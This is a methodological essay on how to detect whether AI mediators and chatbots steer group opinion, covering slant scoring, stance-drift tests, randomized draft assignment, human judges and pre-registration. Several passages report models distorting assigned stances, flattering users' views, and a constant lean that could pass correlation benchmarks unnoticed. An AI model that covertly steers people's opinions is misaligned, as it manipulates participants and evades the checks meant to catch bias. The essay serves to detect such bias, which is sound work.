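Tessler and colleagues had several reasons to think the machine was fair. In their main experiments, 96% of the group statements scored within the range of the opinions they were based on. The team also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, which was more than the minority's share of the group.

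They also checked whether people had moved towards the majority just because they read more statements on the majority's side. The estimated effect was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, which is no evidence of a link.

For the assembly, they tested whether a group's agree bias predicted the proportion of its members who moved towards agreeing. If the model's bias had driven the shifts, groups with more one-sided statements should have moved further. The estimate was b = 0.11 (SE = 0.07, P = 0.152). They concluded that this "argues against the claim" that the model's bias drove the shifts.

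This is a sensible test, and few studies of AI mediation have attempted anything like it. A common shift would not prove that the AI caused it, since people in the experiment by Li and colleagues shifted in a common direction without using an AI. But the article's summary states that the shifts were not attributable to bias, which is a stronger claim than its results section makes. The explainer *Habermas Machine* calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc", but agrees that finding ways to demonstrate neutrality is important.

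### What the test could have missed

The 95% confidence interval for b is about −0.03 to 0.25. If both variables are proportions, as the article describes, b = 0.25 means that moving from half of the statements on the "agree" side to all of them would lead another 12.5% of members to move that way. Support for easier asylum entry rose by 12 percentage points. The two quantities aren't quite the same, but the interval includes effects of the size that the test was supposed to rule out. The point estimate, 0.11, is also in the direction that steering would produce. Showing that the effect is negligible would require an equivalence test, which this result would pass only if the equivalence margin were very wide.

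Errors in the slant score make the problem worse. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, with the rest being noise. Random noise in the predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero:

estimated b = reliability × true b

If the reliability of the agree bias is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.22, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.49. The correction doubles the standard error as well as the estimate, so the P value stays the same and the result still isn't evidence of steering. But the interval is wider, so the test ruled out even less than it seemed to.

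Nobody has published the real reliability, but 0.5 isn't pessimistic. Slant is the difference between two scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the real variation they share while keeping the noise from both. If the statement and the median opinion each have a reliability of 0.7, and their true positions have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the difference is only 0.48. The correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings is only partly reassuring, because it comes from opinions across the whole scale, and it is easier to tell a supporter from an opponent than a fair compromise from a slightly tilted one.

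Embeddings can also place sentences with opposite meanings close together. *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a classroom tool, reports that "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" had very similar embeddings because both are about objects and shape. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that generic embeddings do poorly when a negation or an antonym reverses a sentence's meaning. Group statements often contain such negations, as in "the group does not support fines, but...".

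The quality of the axis can also vary by topic. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used embeddings to score conversations in which an AI argued for a position that most users initially opposed. The axis separated the AI's messages from the users' first replies by 1.42 standard deviations on the topic of social media, but by only 0.37 on surveillance. Movement along the axis also did not correlate significantly with users' self-reported attitude change, while scores from a GPT model correlated modestly with it. Comparing each statement with its own group's median, as Tessler and colleagues did, avoids comparing raw scores between topics. But on a topic where the axis works badly, which side of the median a statement falls on will be nearly random.

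The median can mislead even when every score is accurate. If five opinions score 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the median is 0.7 but the average is 0.56, so a statement that weights everyone equally falls on the "disagree" side of the median. In the mirror-image group, an equally fair statement falls on the "agree" side. The agree bias therefore partly reflects which side had the majority. In the main experiments, people tended to move towards their group's majority, so groups that mostly agreed would combine a low agree bias with a shift towards agreeing, which could hide real steering. Regression to the mean would have the opposite effect and could look like steering, so the analysis has to adjust for where each group started.

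### A slant that every group shares

Every group in the assembly also had the same mediator, a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. If all the statements on a question share a slant, comparing groups can't show its effect, just as swapping one model for another can't show the effect of a push that both models share.

Suppose the machine's asylum statements sat one point too far towards "yes" in every group, and this moved every group up by half a point. Because the slant would be the same in every group, there would be no slope relating opinion change to slant, even though the slant had caused the entire shift.

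A lean in the model would probably look like this, since the same model reads similar opinions on the same question dozens of times. Slant does vary between questions, but there were only nine questions, and they differed in many other ways.

The average slant on each question would be more informative. If statements about asylum were consistently further towards "yes" than the opinions justified, the average would show it even if the slant were the same in every group. The deliberation data are public, so somebody could check. They would have to allow for a constant scoring error, because polished machine prose might score higher than hurried human prose that takes the same position.

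The groups also didn't receive their slant at random. A group with an eloquent supporter of votes at 16 might get a more favourable statement and also be persuaded by that person, which would produce a positive b without any steering. A group of stubborn opponents might receive a slanted first statement, object to it and get a more balanced revision. The final text partly reflects how the group reacted to earlier text, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than 0.11.

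Tessler and colleagues take a more cautious position in their later essay than the 2024 summary does. They ask how to ensure that the machine derives its statements "fairly and faithfully" from participants. They argue that designers should build fairness into the system and keep checking it with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings.

### Whether models keep the position they receive

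Researchers can also test for slant without any groups, by giving a model a known position and checking whether its text still expresses it. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stance Drift* with nine models and 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". Their "drift" is a change in a message, not in anybody's opinion. They gave each model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. A second copy of the same model then read the argument, without seeing the instruction, and picked the stance it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on each proposition.

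The results form a transition matrix, a table with a row for each stance that went in and a column for each stance that came out. If "agree" comes out as "agree strongly" 80 times in 100 and as "agree" 20 times, its row has 0.8 and 0.2 in those columns and zeros elsewhere. A perfect model would have 1 all along the diagonal. The average of the diagonal entries is the stance preservation rate, and none of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the default instructions. The table gives the diagonals for three of them:

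| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong views, but it turned about 82% of mild views into strong views on the same side. Its average rose to 0.775 when it was given more reasoning and asked to review its answers like an impartial third party. However, the same change in reasoning lowered its score for preserving neutrality from 0.72 to 0.61, which would be a bad tradeoff for a mediator.

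A model can have a low preservation rate without favouring one side. If it exaggerates the views of mild supporters and mild opponents equally, the errors cancel in a balanced group. GPT-4.1 had the best average preservation rate of the nine models, but it turned mild disagreement into strong disagreement about twice as often as it turned mild agreement into strong agreement (roughly 83% against 40%). The average doesn't show this difference, so a test of a mediator should also report the direction of the errors.

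Some of the errors come from the model that reads the argument. Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI. When GPT-5.4 was told to agree mildly, most annotators read all 20 arguments as disagreeing, so GPT-5.4 had reversed the position. When it was told to disagree mildly, most annotators saw mild disagreement, so the model reading the arguments had exaggerated it. The test covered a single proposition, and an unusual one for an AI to argue about, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on a model alone to judge another model's slant.

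The models also had an easier task than a mediator does. They received one explicit stance, while a mediator has to work out five people's positions from their own words and then merge them.

### Evidence from models and evidence from people

None of this shows whether slanted text changes anyone's mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis and colleagues, doesn't show this either, despite its title, because it simulates collective opinion and nobody read the AI-edited posts and reported an opinion. Nine language models edited posts and arguments written by people, and classifiers based on embeddings then scored the edits. The classifiers correctly told "for" from "against" in 87% to 90% of the human texts.

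The effect on opinion comes from equations that they ran on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. Each simulated person repeatedly averages their original opinion, with weight λ, and what they see of their neighbours' opinions. As in the formula for edited posts given earlier, m is the share of an opinion that survives the AI's editing. In a simple version of the network, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

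(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

When m is 0.8, the multiplier is 1.6 for fairly stubborn people (λ = 0.3) and 3.2 for more persuadable ones (λ = 0.1). It reached 8.9 in the simulations. Other researchers have tested the underlying model of social influence against human behaviour, but not with an AI editing the messages. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study with real users.

They also audited a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. For 78 human-written posts about abortion, Grok produced 1,170 explanatory claims, which GPT-5.4 classified. Grok backed up anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, by 24 percentage points. By removing X's four guidelines one at a time, the researchers traced the imbalance to the one about challenging "mainstream narratives". This is again evidence about text, but the method would suit a mediator well, since a developer could remove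 its instructions one by one and see which of them tilts the group statements.

The best evidence from human participants is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 people wrote paragraphs about political propositions, then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without being told who or what had written them. On a scale from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in the AI version than in their own. The writers still preferred the AI version 63% of the time and left it unedited 77% of the time.

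In a follow-up, nearly 8,000 new readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.4 points further than human ones. This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly distorted readers' impressions of the writer, and undetectable where it had distorted them only slightly.

This doesn't establish that slant changed opinions, because "distortion" was an average over 20 qualities, including clarity and confidence as well as political stance. Exaggerating people's views on both sides is also different from favouring one side. The AI changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weak, so the high-distortion comparison may have set it against poor human paragraphs, which it could easily beat without any slant.

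### Choosing the group statement at random

Randomly assigning slant is the surest way to measure its effect. Researchers have done this with individual readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, for example, reports an experiment with mock search results in which the assigned framing affected readers' attitudes, what they intended to do and which policies they supported. If a mediator drafts many candidate texts, researchers can do the same with groups.

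The Habermas Machine writes sixteen candidate statements for each group. A researcher could score them all for slant, discard any with low predicted approval, and keep two that are about equally far from the group's average opinion, on opposite sides, and matched in length and predicted approval. A coin flip would then decide which one the group reads. An eloquent supporter of votes at 16 would no longer confound the comparison, because the choice of statement wouldn't depend on who is in the group.

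Drafts from a single model can differ enough in slant for this comparison to work. Röttger and colleagues had a model write several versions of a paragraph and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one that best preserved the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, while instructing the model to preserve the stance made no significant difference. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph also fell, from 59% to 49%. If people prefer slanted drafts, it will be harder to find two that match on approval, and the pair may differ less in slant than the researcher wanted.

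Random assignment also keeps noise in the slant score from biasing the estimated effect. Suppose groups that receive the "yes"-leaning draft finish 0.15 points higher than the others, and independent readers place those drafts 0.5 points further towards "yes". Dividing 0.15 by 0.5 gives 0.3 points of opinion change per point of slant. Noise doesn't pull this result towards zero, because random errors in scoring individual drafts average out of both figures. If the machine's usual statements are 0.2 points too favourable, they would move groups by about 0.06 points, assuming that the effect is proportional to slant and that slant is the only relevant difference between the drafts.

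With a standard deviation of 0.8 between groups, the study would need about 450 groups in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 0.15. Adjusting for initial ratings would reduce this number, and so would a wider gap between the drafts. But drafts that the machine would rarely have selected provide weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Each group should see only one statement, because the usual procedure of showing several and holding a vote would let the group undo the random assignment. The researcher also has to choose whether to stop before the critiques, which isolates the effect of the first text, or let the machine revise as usual. An organiser would want to know the result of the full process, because it shows whether the critique round corrects the slant. The researcher can truthfully tell participants that chance will decide which of several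 drafts they read.

### Asking people whether the statement follows from the opinions

Both the average slant and the random design require a trustworthy measure of slant, which human judges can provide. One set of judges would read only a group's opinions and mark where a fair group statement should fall on the seven-point scale. Another set would read only the statement and mark the position it expresses. Neither set should know who or what wrote the statement. The slant is the second mark minus the first. Because it has a direction, researchers can average it over all the groups on a question. An average of half a point towards "yes" on asylum would show that the machine has a common slant, even if the slant were the same in every group.

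Tessler and colleagues asked outside raters whether statements were a fair summary. But a fairness rating doesn't show which side a statement favors, so a statement that is unfair to supporters gets the same score as one that is equally unfair to opponents.

Individual judges disagree a good deal, so each text needs several. If the reliability of one judge is ρ, the reliability of the average of k judges is

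kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the average rating has a reliability of 0.68 with five judges and 0.81 with ten. Röttger and colleagues had about ten readers per paragraph. The citizens' assembly had roughly 40 groups and nine questions, so using ten judges for each final statement would require about 3,600 judgements, plus the same number for the sets of opinions.

Collecting human ratings on a large scale is feasible, as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 4,500 of them for AI summaries. It also found that no general-purpose model's ratings had a correlation above 0.4 with people's, which is a reason not to use a language model as a cheap replacement for human raters. However, its human ratings don't measure slant in the sense needed here, because each annotator wrote an opinion and rated how well the summary represented it, but that opinion wasn't among those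 the model had summarised.

Judges can also find slant that a position score would miss. Suppose a group gives three arguments for votes at 16 and three against, and the statement keeps all three in favour but only one against. If the statement ends by saying that the group remains divided, an embedding may well place it in the middle. Judges who check the statement against the opinions argument by argument would notice the two omissions. They could also mark each claim that no participant made, such as the machine's proposal to raise turnout without coercion.

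The judges will have political views of their own, so researchers should recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents of each proposition and report their ratings separately. If supporters rate a statement half a point too hostile and opponents rate it half a point too favourable, it is probably close to fair. If both groups rate it too favourable, the text has a slant that the judges' own politics cannot easily explain.

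## Judging a shift against right answers and past human deliberation

Even a perfect measure of slant only compares a text with the opinions that went into it, and sometimes a group should move away from those opinions. Suppose most members of an assembly believe that a proposed carbon tax would cost a typical household £900 a year, when the true figure is £200. A mediator that passes on the true figure will probably raise support in nearly every group. A mediator that makes up a low figure for a tax that actually costs £900 will probably do the same. The ratings alone can't distinguish the two cases, so only someone who knows the real cost can tell which groups learned something.

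Researchers therefore need a standard from outside the session. They can give groups a task that has a right answer, or look at how opinions moved when people deliberated on the same question without an AI.

### Choosing the right candidate

The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues was designed to have a right answer. Groups of three chose among candidates A, B and C for an academic post, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes. All three members saw four of these ratings, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

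| Who could see them | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before the discussion, member 1 has reason to prefer A, member 2 has reason to prefer B, and member 3 has reason to prefer C. They can be sure that A is best only if they pool what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task.

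All three members chose A in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). With an LLM facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. With the two kinds of facilitator combined, the difference from groups without one was 24 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 41). The facilitator could learn the ratings only from what people typed, so it could not have been pushing groups towards an answer it already knew.

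Some of that improvement probably reflects learning. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3 private facts about A on average, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. But a group only counted as correct if it was unanimous, and facilitation also multiplied the odds of a unanimous vote by 4.4. If 60% of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, that would raise the share to 87% with one. Even if facilitation had no effect on which candidate the unanimous groups chose, the share of groups agreeing on A would then rise from 32.6% to about 47%, which is more than half of the improvement.

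Córdova and colleagues also checked which members had good grounds for choosing A, given their own information and everything said in the chat. Among groups where no member did, 1 of the 8 without a facilitator and 6 of the 11 with one still chose A. These numbers are far too small to settle anything, but they illustrate that a group can reach the right answer without having good grounds for it.

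### When everybody starts with the same wrong favourite

Alsobay et al. gave groups of five a harder task, choosing a host city. The best city had six more good facts than bad ones, and the runner-up had two more. But the experimenters distributed the facts so that each member's own information favoured the runner-up.

The LLM facilitator got more facts into the chat, yet only 23% of its groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of those with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups with the LLM had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen correctly. Convergence was not evidence of learning, since every member reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups, but about three quarters of all the groups picked the wrong city.

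The two experiments differ in both facilitator and task, so we can't say exactly why only one succeeded. Alsobay et al. used an older model that wrote every 90 seconds, while the hiring task's facilitator intervened when it judged that a message would help. But in the hiring task one member started out with the right candidate, an advantage no member of the city groups had. The city task may be the better guide to political discussions in which nearly everyone shares a misconception.

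### How far this carries to questions of value

The hiring task has a correct answer because the experimenters announced a rule for finding it. No such rule exists for deciding whether 16-year-olds should vote, and people who know all the same facts can still disagree. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

A good result on a hidden profile task shows that a mediator is competent, which is worth knowing before comparing it with another mediator, but doesn't show that it is neutral. A language model presumably isn't biased about fictional job candidates, so it could handle their ratings carefully and still write slanted statements about asylum.

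Researchers can still use right answers in a political study by testing factual beliefs that bear on the question, but the result depends on which facts they test. Suppose a quiz has three facts that supporters of voting at 16 often cite and three that opponents often cite. If a mediator's groups go from 40% to 70% correct on the supporters' facts and stay at 40% on the opponents', they have learned something true, but the mediator has taught only one side's case. The total score would rise from 40% to 55% and hide this imbalance.

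### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

For questions without a right answer, the obvious comparison is with what people think after deliberating carefully among themselves. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turns this comparison into a test. It uses 65 proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy, from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. More than half of the proposals concerned how AI chatbots should behave and came from the American part of Meta's 2023 poll.

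They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. Conversations on the assigned topics lasted about ten minutes. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after chatting.

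For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after talking to a model with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both on the general political questions (P = 0.02) and on the chatbot questions (P = 0.01). Across that many independent proposals, these P values would correspond roughly to an ordinary correlation of 0.43, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.43, the polls would account for less than a fifth of the variation in how the chatbots moved people. Random error in both sets of averages weakens the correlation, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, so the true resemblance is probably closer.

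People who had talked about travel showed no significant association (P = 0.46 and P = 0.26). This suggests that the content of the conversation mattered, but this group was only a third as large, so its averages are about 1.7 times as noisy. Directly testing the difference between the two correlations would give stronger evidence.

The association held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion, so it doesn't come from one party's members alone. But the chatbots did not bring the parties closer together. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points, in line with what Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) had reported about the 2019 poll. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was practically unchanged (up 0.03), and opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have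 told people what they wanted to hear. A model can therefore shift opinions in the same direction as deliberation does without producing any convergence.

### A perfect correlation with a constant push

A correlation shows whether the proposals that gained most in the polls also gained most with the chatbots. It ignores any push that applies equally to all of them. Here are four imaginary proposals, worded so that a higher rating is always further to the left:

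| | Change in the poll | Change with a fair chatbot | Change with a slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Proposal 2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Proposal 3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Proposal 4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

The fair chatbot moves people half as far as the poll did. The slanted one does the same and then adds 0.6 points to everything. Both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the poll, although the slanted chatbot moves people left on two proposals where deliberation moved them right. To find the push, an analyst has to fit a line,

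change with chatbot = a + b × change in poll

and look at a, which is 0 for the fair chatbot and 0.6 for the slanted one. The correlation says nothing about a.

A shared lean can even create a correlation. Suppose a poll moves people 0.5 points to the left on each of six proposals, and a chatbot moves them 0.3 points to the left on each. Three of the proposals are left-wing, such as a wealth tax, and three are right-wing, such as a lower corporate tax rate. Measured as support for the proposal, the poll's changes are +0.5 on the left-wing proposals and −0.5 on the right-wing ones, and the chatbot's are +0.3 and −0.3. The correlation is again 1, entirely because of the lean. The political questions in DeliberationBench also mix left-wing and right-wing proposals.

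Shared facts could produce the same result. If wind power is cheaper than most people think, support for it will rise whether they learn this from a balanced briefing or an honest chatbot. Support could also rise because the briefing and the chatbot are both biased towards wind power, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two cases. Hewitt and colleagues find it mildly reassuring that the six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly after correcting for multiple tests, but that comparison would not reveal a bias shared by all six.

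### Whether the polls are neutral

If the Deliberative Polls behind the benchmark favour particular values, the benchmark will too. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) tested for this using 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly in polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how liberal or conservative each statement was, and scored it on several other values. If polls push people to the left, liberal statements should gain support and conservative ones should lose it.

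Gastil and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between a statement's liberalism and its change in support. With 65 statements, the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.26, so a modest lean in either direction remains possible. They acknowledge that they could rule out only medium or large effects.

Other values did seem to matter. Participants moved towards cosmopolitan statements, which look beyond national borders (a correlation of 0.21), and perhaps towards egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist ones (0.11). The evidence is weak, because the tests were one-sided and only the cosmopolitan result passed the usual significance threshold. The collectivism figures also don't match. A correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements would give a P value of about 0.19, not the reported 0.09, so one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

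The shifts were clearest on the 25 statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs, with correlations of 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Either shared learning or slanted briefing materials could produce this pattern. Gastil and colleagues also suggest that asking people to seek the common good may prime them to favour collective solutions. In that case, even a perfectly run poll would tilt towards collective solutions, and so would any mediator that matched its results.

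Opinion also shifted differently across the polls in the benchmark. Levine's *The "America in One Room" experiment* reports that in the 2019 poll, proposals further to the right typically lost support among Republicans, and proposals further to the left lost support among Democrats. Stanford CDDRL's *Together For Our Planet* (2021) reports that in the 2021 climate poll, opinion on nearly every proposition moved towards doing more about climate change, generally in both parties. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, calls climate change the most important existential issue facing humanity and hopes to find policies that speed the move away from fossil fuels.

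An organiser's opinions don't prove that the briefing was slanted. Support for new nuclear power stations also rose, which a simple push to the left wouldn't produce. A question-and-answer document from the Stanford Woods Institute attributes the changes generally to people having learned more, and that may well be right. But a chatbot that leaned towards climate action would match this poll very closely, whether or not the poll was fair.

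### The case for using the polls anyway

The benchmark's makers know it has limits. In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt ask readers to assume that opinions in Deliberative Polls change mainly through good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. People who disagree about the wealth tax can still agree that these are fair ways to form an opinion on it. That is the approach's main attraction, because a standard based on a list of correct opinions would convince only people who already held them.

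They also don't treat a correlation of 1 as the goal or want developers to train models towards it. A model might supply information that a poll's experts left out, and moving people in the opposite direction from the poll could then be an improvement. They admit that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and that the views of another random sample of citizens might have shifted differently. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning that calls for investigation.

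This is a convincing defence of using the benchmark as a warning sign. If a mediator regularly moved people in the opposite direction from human deliberation, its makers would need to explain why. The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects". The correlation doesn't support so strong a claim, because a model that added a constant push in one direction could earn the same score.

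Applying the test to a mediator would also require new data, because the 4,088 participants each talked to a chatbot alone and produced no group statement. An assembly could discuss proposals from a recent poll in the same country, and researchers could then estimate both a and b once coders had rated which side each proposal favours. The poll has to be recent because the relevant facts can change within a few years, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Human mediators working alongside the AI avoid this problem, though their groups won't usually have had a poll's briefings and experts. Average changes can also hide shifts in who agrees with whom, which Goyal and colleagues found in the 2023 Meta poll.

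### Opinions weeks later

There is evidence that a real change of mind can wear off and that a manufactured one can last. In the Swedish choice-blindness research, an experimenter's trick shifted people's political attitudes, and part of the shift was still there a week later.

The 2019 poll is an example of the reverse. Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that a weekend of discussion brought the parties' averages closer together on 20 of 26 polarised proposals, and that the researchers surveyed people three more times in late 2020. According to the education site PolicyEd (2022), participants eventually returned to their old views, although they remained more active in civic life. They had read balanced materials and questioned experts, so at least some of the original shift was probably genuine. People can return to their old views because they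 forget the arguments and go home to the same friends and news.

A follow-up survey is more useful when researchers have randomly assigned groups to mediators with different leans. Suppose ratings rise by 1.0 point with mediator A and 0.4 with mediator B, a steering effect of 0.6. Six weeks later, the groups are 0.5 and 0.4 above where they started. Most of the steering effect has gone, but a rise of about 0.4 points remains in both groups. That rise doesn't depend on the difference between A and B, though a lean they share could have caused it. The researchers would also need a survey-only baseline over the same six weeks.

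Dropout can also make a change of mind look more durable than it was, because people who regret the change may skip the later survey. Researchers should therefore compare the earlier ratings of people who answered that survey with those of people who didn't.

How much it matters whether a shift lasts depends on what the session is for. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* used a one-year follow-up to examine whether deliberation affects how people vote, and a shift that fades within a month matters little there. But if an assembly votes on its recommendations at the end of its final session, the full effect of a slanted statement will show up in them, even if every member has returned to their old opinion by the time the government replies.

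## Fixing the drift test before data are collected

A study with several questions, models and outcome measures gives researchers many chances to find a shift in the direction of a mediator's lean. Suppose an assembly rates nine propositions, as the Habermas Machine's did, and nothing moves opinion on any of them. If the researchers test each one at the 5% level, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. With three models and two outcome measures there are 54 tests, and the chance is about 94%. (This treats the tests as independent. Overlapping measures would bring it down somewhat.)

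Researchers can easily explain a false alarm afterwards. They can attribute a rise in support for asylum seekers to the model leaning left, and a fall to the model overcompensating. Predicting the direction in advance rules out half of all false alarms, but with nine questions there is still a 20% chance of at least one in the predicted direction. Choosing what to report after seeing the results also lets a developer clear a mediator that does steer, by reporting only the one measure that showed no drift.

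The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Psychologists took it up after many published findings failed to replicate. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

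Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI especially need pre-registration, because trying another prompt costs pennies. To show the danger, the paper tests whether an anchor pulls language models' estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other reasonable choices. Some combinations produced a strong pull, some produced none, and some pushed estimates away from the anchor. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present the result as robust.

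Participants are too expensive for researchers to rerun a mediation study with 100 live groups until the result suits them. But running the mediator costs little, so they can try fifty prompts on simulated groups beforehand. They can also try fifty ways of scoring slant afterwards.

### What goes into the plan

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | Nine propositions in their exact wording |
| Lean | Each mediator's score on a fixed set of test opinions, for each proposition |
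| Prediction | Groups with mediator A finish closer to A's side than groups with B |
| Mediator | Dated model version, full prompts, settings, number of drafts |
| Primary outcome | Final position rating on a seven-point scale |
| Exclusions | Groups that never received a statement; second visits by the same person |
| Dropouts | Keep a group if four of its five members finish; report losses for each arm |
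| Counts as steering | The 95% interval for S lies above zero |
| Counts as negligible | The 90% interval for S lies between −0.3 and 0.3 |

One model name can cover several versions, and a provider may change a model without renaming it, so the name alone is not enough to identify the model. Parisi and colleagues set a good example by giving the date of each version they used, the settings and the full prompts. Storing all inputs and outputs is also worthwhile, in case the provider later withdraws that version.

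Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilots, including how many prompts they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. This responds to the objection that someone could explore privately and then register only the version that worked. A dishonest researcher could still lie, but the lie would be in a dated public document.

Exclusion rules also need to be fixed in advance, because they can remove a lot of data. Córdova and colleagues dropped 48 of 186 groups under rules they had registered. In 42 groups a member never cast a final vote, in 4 a member sent no messages, and in 2 the group wrote fewer than ten messages in total. Because the rules came first, the researchers couldn't have chosen which groups to drop based on how the groups voted.

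Even with a registered rule, the mediator can influence who leaves. If a slanted statement drives opponents away, the rule will remove their groups. Li and colleagues, who recruited 1,465 people and ended with 1,173, checked for this and found no significant difference in losses between conditions. A stricter plan would be to repeat the main analysis with the missing ratings filled in, first as if everyone who left had kept their initial view, then as if they had moved a point away from the mediator's side. If the conclusion holds in both cases, the dropouts probably don't explain it.

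### One equation for all the questions

The simplest protection against 54 tests is to run one. First, recode every rating so that a higher number is closer to the side that mediator A favours relative to B. Then, for each person i in group g answering question q, fit

final rating = α_q + b × initial rating + S × A_g + error

The constant α_q differs by question because some propositions are more popular than others. The coefficient b is how much of the initial rating carries over. A_g is 1 if the group had mediator A and 0 if it had B, so S is the steering effect in rating points, averaged over the questions. A study with more than two arms adds one such term for each arm beyond the second.

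Pooling the nine questions can hide steering on one of them. If A steers strongly on asylum and not at all on the other eight, S will be small. The plan can include nine separate tests as a secondary analysis, but it then has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by nine, which gives a level of 0.56% for each test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings instead of the chance of having any. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Li and colleagues used it for their three main comparisons of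 discussion quality, which had p-values of 0.009, 0.026 and 0.704. The limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, so the first two pass. Under Bonferroni, the limit would be 0.017 for all three and only the first would pass.

Correcting for multiple tests can make an apparently significant result non-significant. Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences between their six chatbots on each of 12 topics and found one on emissions targets, with p = 0.01. Multiplying by 12 to correct for the number of topics gives 0.12, so they were right to give the result little weight.

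### People in a group are not independent

The equation needs one more precaution. Five people who read the same statement share whatever was unusual about it, so they provide less information than five strangers would. The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If ρ is 0, groupmates are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1 they all give the same answer. With m people in each group, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent people by the design effect,

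design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of five with ρ = 0.1, this is 1.4. The analysis can allow for it by clustering standard errors by group, which means calculating them from how much whole groups vary. Clustering also accounts for each group answering several questions. It works well with dozens of groups but is unreliable with a handful. A simpler alternative is to average each group's ratings and analyse one number per group.

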